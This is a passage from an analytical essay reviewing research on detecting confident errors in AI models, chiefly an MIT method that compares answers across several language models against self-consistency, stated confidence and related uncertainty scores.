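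The medical results fit this account, since ensembles there improved accuracy without consistently improving the ranking of errors. Jaeger and colleagues' comparison of their two types of network fits it too. On CIFAR-100, the convolutional network was right 75.1% of the time and the vision transformer 91.6%. The AURC of softmax confidence was 0.070 for the convolutional network and 0.014 for the transformer, but the AUROC for errors rose only from 0.874 to 0.903, so most of the improvement in AURC came from making fewer errors. The transformer had the advantages of its size and pretraining on ImageNet, but it was less accurate than the convolutional network on wildlife photographs.

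The objection is strong as an argument about how to spend a fixed budget, but weaker against the MIT claim. Replacing a network with a larger one removes some errors, but the user still has only one model's confidence to help identify the rest. Many users can't replace the network because they rely on a model that another company trained, but they can put the same question to a second model.

The finding about diversity is a more serious problem because it concerns disagreement itself, not just the averaged prediction. But it is about unfamiliar images, and how well a score works on those is weak evidence of how well it predicts errors on familiar ones.

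## Tests on language models

Before ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were available, researchers who wanted to compare models on text had to train an ensemble. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, used ensembles for translation and speech recognition. They separated total uncertainty from knowledge uncertainty, their name for the epistemic part, and tested the detection of errors and of unfamiliar inputs separately. They noted that knowledge uncertainty was particularly useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs, which differs from MIT's claim.

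An ensemble's entropy is harder to compute for text than for images. An image classifier has a fixed list of classes, but a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than $10^{89}$ sequences of 20 tokens. Malinin and Gales therefore estimated entropy from a small set of likely sequences. Entropy over sequences also counts different wordings of one answer, such as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", as different outputs.

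Kuhn and colleagues (2023) introduced semantic entropy to solve this problem. The user samples several answers from one model, a separate program groups those with the same meaning, and the score is the entropy of the groups. If eight of ten answers mean "Paris" and two mean "Lyon", semantic entropy is 0.72 bits. If all ten mean "Lyon", it is zero, so semantic entropy misses repeated errors, as self-consistency does.

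Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues prompted a model with its own earlier answers and measured how inconsistent its new answers were. A model that has learned Australia's capital should still answer "Canberra" after reading that an earlier answer was "Sydney", while a model that is guessing may switch. But if a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its earlier answers match what it would have said anyway, so the method would find little inconsistency.

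Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, investigated how much scores based on one model's repeated answers could improve. To estimate the best result any such score could achieve, they trained a neural network to predict errors from the pairwise agreement between a model's answers. For Llama 2 13B and Mixtral 8x7B (both 2023) and Llama 3 70B (2024), the best existing scores were already close to this estimate. Adding answers from a second model, the verifier, raised the estimate, sometimes even when the verifier was the weaker model.

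To save computation, Xue and colleagues call the verifier only when self-consistency is in a middle range. They accept very consistent answers without checking them. Hamidieh and colleagues object that this lets confident errors through, since those are among the most consistent answers.

### What the MIT score measures

The self-consistency score used by Hamidieh and colleagues is one minus the average similarity between a model's own answers. For total uncertainty, they compare the model's answers $r_1,\dots,r_n$ with the answers $r^{(i)}_1,\dots,r^{(i)}_n$ from each of $m$ comparison models:

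$$\text{total}=1-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s\big(r_k,r^{(i)}_j\big)$$

Epistemic uncertainty is this number minus the self-consistency score, which they call aleatoric. Adding the aleatoric part back cancels the subtraction:

$$\text{aleatoric}+\text{epistemic}=\text{aleatoric}+(\text{total}-\text{aleatoric})=\text{total}$$

"Total uncertainty" is therefore the average dissimilarity between one model's answers and the comparison models' answers. The examples below have two possible answers, A and B, and similarity is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't.

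| Tested model | Comparison models | Self-consistency score | Total | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | Always A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always A | Half always A, half always B | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always A | Always B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B equally often | A and B equally often | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A 60% of the time, B 40% | Always A | 0.48 | 0.40 | −0.08 |

When the tested model always gives the same answer, the self-consistency score is zero and the epistemic and total scores are equal. Like mutual information, the epistemic score is zero when every model picks A or B at random.

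The epistemic score in the last row is negative, which is odd for a score meant to measure distance from an ideal model. Hamidieh and colleagues call their measure a one-sided discrepancy. Swapping the two sides gives 0.40, and the two results add up to 0.32, a standard squared distance that can never be negative.

### The experiments

The main experiments used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all released in 2024: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen2.5. The ten tasks were seven kinds of question answering, plus school mathematics, translation and summarisation. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, judged whether each answer was right by comparing it with reference answers. *Uncovering Confident Failures*, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2025 and describes the same method, seems to be an earlier version of the work.

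To keep the comparison fair, Hamidieh and colleagues sampled ten answers from the tested model to measure self-consistency, and two from each of the five models to measure total uncertainty. The five seem to include the tested model. If so, about a fifth of the total score still measures that model's consistency with itself.

In the test closest to the MIT claim, Hamidieh and colleagues pooled the answers from all tasks and kept the 5% with the highest self-consistency. Wrong answers in this group had significantly higher epistemic scores than right ones. The researchers also divided the answers into thirds by self-consistency. In the most consistent third, wrong answers had higher epistemic scores on average for every model and every task, but the difference was smaller in the other two thirds.

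This is good evidence that other models can provide information about confident errors that self-consistency misses. But Hamidieh and colleagues present it as a difference between two distributions, so a user can't work out what share of confident errors a given cut-off would catch or how many false alarms it would produce.

They also tested two commercial models, GPT-4o (2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025), on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Total uncertainty separated GPT-4o's wrong answers from its right ones with an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.59 for self-consistency. For Claude the figures were 0.58 and 0.53. A score of 0.58 is not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

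Comparing answers from different models worked better than sampling one model repeatedly. On TriviaQA, twenty answers from Granite gave an AUROC of 0.74, while one answer from each of the five models gave 0.90. Hamidieh and colleagues also compared a model with copies of itself whose weights they had altered with random noise. This sometimes helped, but less than using models from other vendors.

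### Results by task

The next table gives averages over the five models. Lower is better for AURC and higher is better for AUROC.

| Task | AURC, self-consistency | AURC, epistemic alone | AURC, total | AUROC, self-consistency | AUROC, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA (questions, some ambiguous) | 0.325 | 0.456 | 0.278 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| CoQA (conversations about a text) | 0.026 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
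| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.391 | 0.441 | 0.335 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| HotpotQA (combining several documents) | 0.304 | 0.257 | 0.206 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| NQ-open (real users' questions) | 0.388 | 0.484 | 0.323 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| QASPER (scientific papers) | 0.533 | 0.602 | 0.503 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.254 | 0.343 | 0.208 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.220 | 0.251 | 0.195 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
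| WMT16 (German to English) | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.010 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| XSum (summaries) | 0.681 | 0.759 | 0.609 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Total uncertainty has the lowest AURC on all ten tasks. But the epistemic score alone is worse than self-consistency on seven of them, and on translation it is better by only 0.001. Replacing self-consistency with the epistemic score, as a reader of MIT News might do, would usually give worse results. The general improvement comes from comparing answers between models without subtracting anything, and the epistemic score helps mainly among answers that the model repeats consistently.

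The subtraction explains much of this weakness, since it gives low scores to models that are guessing. For Llama on GSM8K, the epistemic score's AUROC was 0.35, so right answers tended to have higher epistemic scores than wrong ones. Sampling noise probably contributes too, because with two answers per model, the self-consistency part of the calculation depends on a single pair.

Some of the largest gains were measured on very few errors. Each model answered only 100 prompts per task, making three to seven mistakes on CoQA (93% to 97% accuracy) and three to nine on translation. Hamidieh and colleagues checked 100 of the judge's decisions on other tasks and disagreed with just under 6% of them. If the judge were equally unreliable on CoQA, it could make as many mistakes as the models did. The improvement on HotpotQA is more convincing because each model made 29 to 42 mistakes there.

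Hamidieh and colleagues compared total uncertainty for Mistral with 15 scores that need only one model. Total uncertainty had an average AUROC of 0.72 over eight question-answering and mathematics tasks, and the best single-model score averaged 0.64. On four of the tasks, however, at least one single-model score did better than total uncertainty. The biggest gap was on GSM8K, where SelfCheckGPT, another method that compares a model's repeated answers, scored 0.77 and total uncertainty scored 0.61. This task-by-task comparison favours the single-model scores because it picks the best of 15 after seeing the results, and none of them did well on every task.

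Hamidieh and colleagues found that the epistemic score worked best on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right, since the models then agree when they are right and their mistakes can still differ. The score worked worst where the models were good at different questions, because a model's correct answer then often conflicts with the others' wrong ones. Summarisation adds another problem, because two good summaries of an article can be quite different.

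On TruthfulQA, neither self-consistency nor total uncertainty did much better than guessing. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to the variety of valid answers. Another possible reason is that models make the same mistakes, since the questions are about common misconceptions.

### Questions with several right answers

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2025) explains mathematically why uncertainty scores work better on questions with one right answer. It defines epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's distribution of answers $p$ to the true distribution $p^*$. If only one answer is right, this divergence equals $-\log p(\text{right answer})$.

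If a model divides its answers equally between two dates, it gives the right date a probability of at most 0.5, so its epistemic uncertainty is at least 1 bit. When a question has only one right answer, highly variable answers therefore guarantee high epistemic uncertainty. Strong disagreement in an ensemble does too, because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction.

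Tomov and colleagues prove that a model with low average loss can't often make confident errors. This weaker guarantee for consistent answers may explain why self-consistency does well on standard tests, but it doesn't help a user find the confident errors that remain.

Neither guarantee holds when a question has several right answers. One of the questions asks for an essential component of the fire triangle, which is made up of heat, oxygen and fuel. Tomov and colleagues estimate the true probabilities as 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen, based on how often the facts occur together in text. Suppose one model always answers heat, another always answers fuel and a third always answers oxygen. Their mutual information is 1.58 bits, the maximum for three answers. But their averaged prediction gives each answer a probability of one third, which is only 0.01 bits from the estimated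 true distribution.

On two datasets of such questions, Tomov and colleagues found that existing methods performed close to chance. This is a serious problem for measuring epistemic uncertainty as they define it, but it is weaker evidence about how well the methods find wrong answers. A model that always answers "oxygen" is right every time, even though its divergence from the true distribution is infinite. It also isn't clear that a good model should answer "heat" 35% of the time because of how often heat appears in texts about fire.

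Ambiguous wording may weaken uncertainty scores less than questions that ask for one of several facts. *MAQA* (2024) reports that the AUROC of these scores fell much more on its own questions with several answers than on ambiguous questions from AmbigQA. Most AmbigQA questions appear to ask for a single answer, so a model may settle on one reading. This fits the MIT results on AmbigQA, where total uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.75.

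In *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), ensembles answered less accurately when questions were ambiguous or left out information. Sampling possible clarifications and averaging over them recovered only some of the lost accuracy.

The Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun (2026) describes another method, from the university POSTECH, that uses a single model's internal activations to separate ambiguity from missing knowledge. The researchers reported consistent results for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. People who use ChatGPT or Claude can't see these activations, but they can compare the two models' answers.

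### How much the other models' knowledge matters

Total uncertainty partly measures whether the other models have the right answer. Xue and colleagues consider a verifier that always gives the true answer. The tested model's average agreement with this verifier is the probability that the tested model is right, so the score would be an excellent guide to error. But the score would depend on the verifier's correct answers, and a user who had such a verifier could use those answers instead.

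The improvement doesn't depend entirely on a stronger second model. Total uncertainty still beat self-consistency when Hamidieh and colleagues compared Mistral 7B with a single model less than half its size. It also beat self-consistency on TriviaQA when the tested model was Qwen2.5 32B and the comparison models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Still, the comparison model's knowledge affects the gain. On TriviaQA, Mistral's gain was larger when the comparison model was larger and more capable. Total uncertainty had a lower AUROC than self-consistency in 8 of the 50 combinations of model and task, and in four of those the tested model was the most accurate of the five on that task. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that disagreement with less reliable models may explain the losses for strong models on XSum.

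A useful further test would compare flagging an answer with replacing it with the most common answer among the five models. If replacement removed most of the flagged errors, the ensemble's main benefit would be better answers. This would resemble Abe and colleagues' conclusion that ensembles of image classifiers help mainly because they are more accurate.

### What a single model can report about itself

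Self-consistency is only one of the confidence scores a single model can provide, so a method that beats it may not beat the others. Tao and colleagues found that hedging language was the best of three confidence scores across 80 models. They excluded methods based on repeated sampling because of the computation involved, so their results don't show whether hedging also beats self-consistency or disagreement between models. The scores were more reliable for subjects that require reasoning, such as mathematics, than for knowledge-heavy ones like law and history. In the MIT experiments, total uncertainty helped more on trivia and HotpotQA than on mathematics, so it and these scores might complement each other.

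In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) got poor results when they asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024, to state its confidence as a number. On GSM8K, its average stated confidence was 98.8%, but it was right only 65% of the time. CoCoA, in the last column, multiplies an uncertainty score based on the answer's probability by the disagreement between repeated answers.

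| Task | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, consistency | AUROC, probability of the answer | AUROC, CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 0.65 | – | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| SQuAD (finding answers in a text) | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| GSM8K | 0.55 | – | 0.84 | 0.79 |

Answer probability did better than consistency on both tasks for which Hobelsberger and colleagues report both scores. However, the scores don't all apply to the same answers. On TriviaQA, the model was right 50% of the time when it stated its confidence and 61% in the probability test. Answer probability did much worse in the MIT experiments, with an average AUROC of 0.57 for Mistral, so the result may depend on the model and the prompt.

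In a small test from September 2026, models' stated confidence was a much better guide to error than agreement among repeated answers. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models from different families the same 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further answers. The models made nine and eight errors, and in six of these 17 cases all three further answers agreed with the wrong answer.

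Stated confidence must have given some warning even of these repeated errors. With nine errors and an AUROC of 0.956, even the worst-ranked error must have had lower stated confidence than about 60% of the right answers. Some errors that a model repeats may therefore be detectable without a second model. But 17 errors are very few, and the stated confidence depended on the prompt. When Meyer and colleagues reworded their question about the same answers without changing its meaning, the stated confidence for 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a cut-off of 0.8.

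Developers can also train a model to predict its own accuracy. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer did this with ten fairly small open models, from Llama 2 (2023) to Qwen3.5 (2026). Before answering each multiple-choice question, the model estimated how likely it was to answer correctly. Without this training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training.

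Yax and colleagues then checked whether the trained confidence followed accuracy or consistency. They measured accuracy as the probability the model assigns to the correct option, and consistency as how concentrated its probabilities are on one option. If a model assigns a probability of 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88.

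On arithmetic questions close to the training data, Qwen3.5's trained confidence correlated 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions about topics outside the training data, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency, and the model was highly confident about many questions on which it consistently chose a wrong option. When Yax and colleagues tested models trained on arithmetic on medicine and general science, the models' confidence also switched from following accuracy to following consistency.

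Yax and colleagues conclude that a model may be unable to detect its own consistent errors, because false beliefs can produce the same internal signal as true ones. This is the best support here for looking beyond a single model, although they didn't test disagreement between models. Their conclusion seems at odds with the high AUROCs that Meyer and colleagues found without any training. The setup of the training study may partly explain the difference, since its models answered without step-by-step reasoning and had to give their confidence before seeing their own answer.

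A language model can also be compared with another kind of model. *LLM Doesn’t Know What It Doesn’t Know*, from 2026, compares Qwen2.5 7B (2024) with XGBoost, a standard method for making predictions from tables, on clinical data. Qwen's average stated confidence stayed between 0.86 and 0.94 whether its accuracy was 49% or 75%. A calibration method that used differences in how the two models weighed the patient's data reduced the expected calibration error from 0.254 to 0.080. This improvement in calibration doesn't show how well the differences ranked wrong predictions above right ones.

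### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a test of the MIT method on the leading models of 2026. The comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges didn't test whether their disagreement found confident errors better than each model's own confidence did. The three models shared some errors, which disagreement between them can't reveal. Each model's confidence may also be more informative than that of the small models in the MIT experiments, since Tao and colleagues found that larger models generally produced better uncertainty estimates. Both are reasons to expect disagreement to have a smaller advantage than it did with the 2024 models. But if newer models still repeat some wrong answers with full confidence, a second model could be useful even if it catches only a minority of them.
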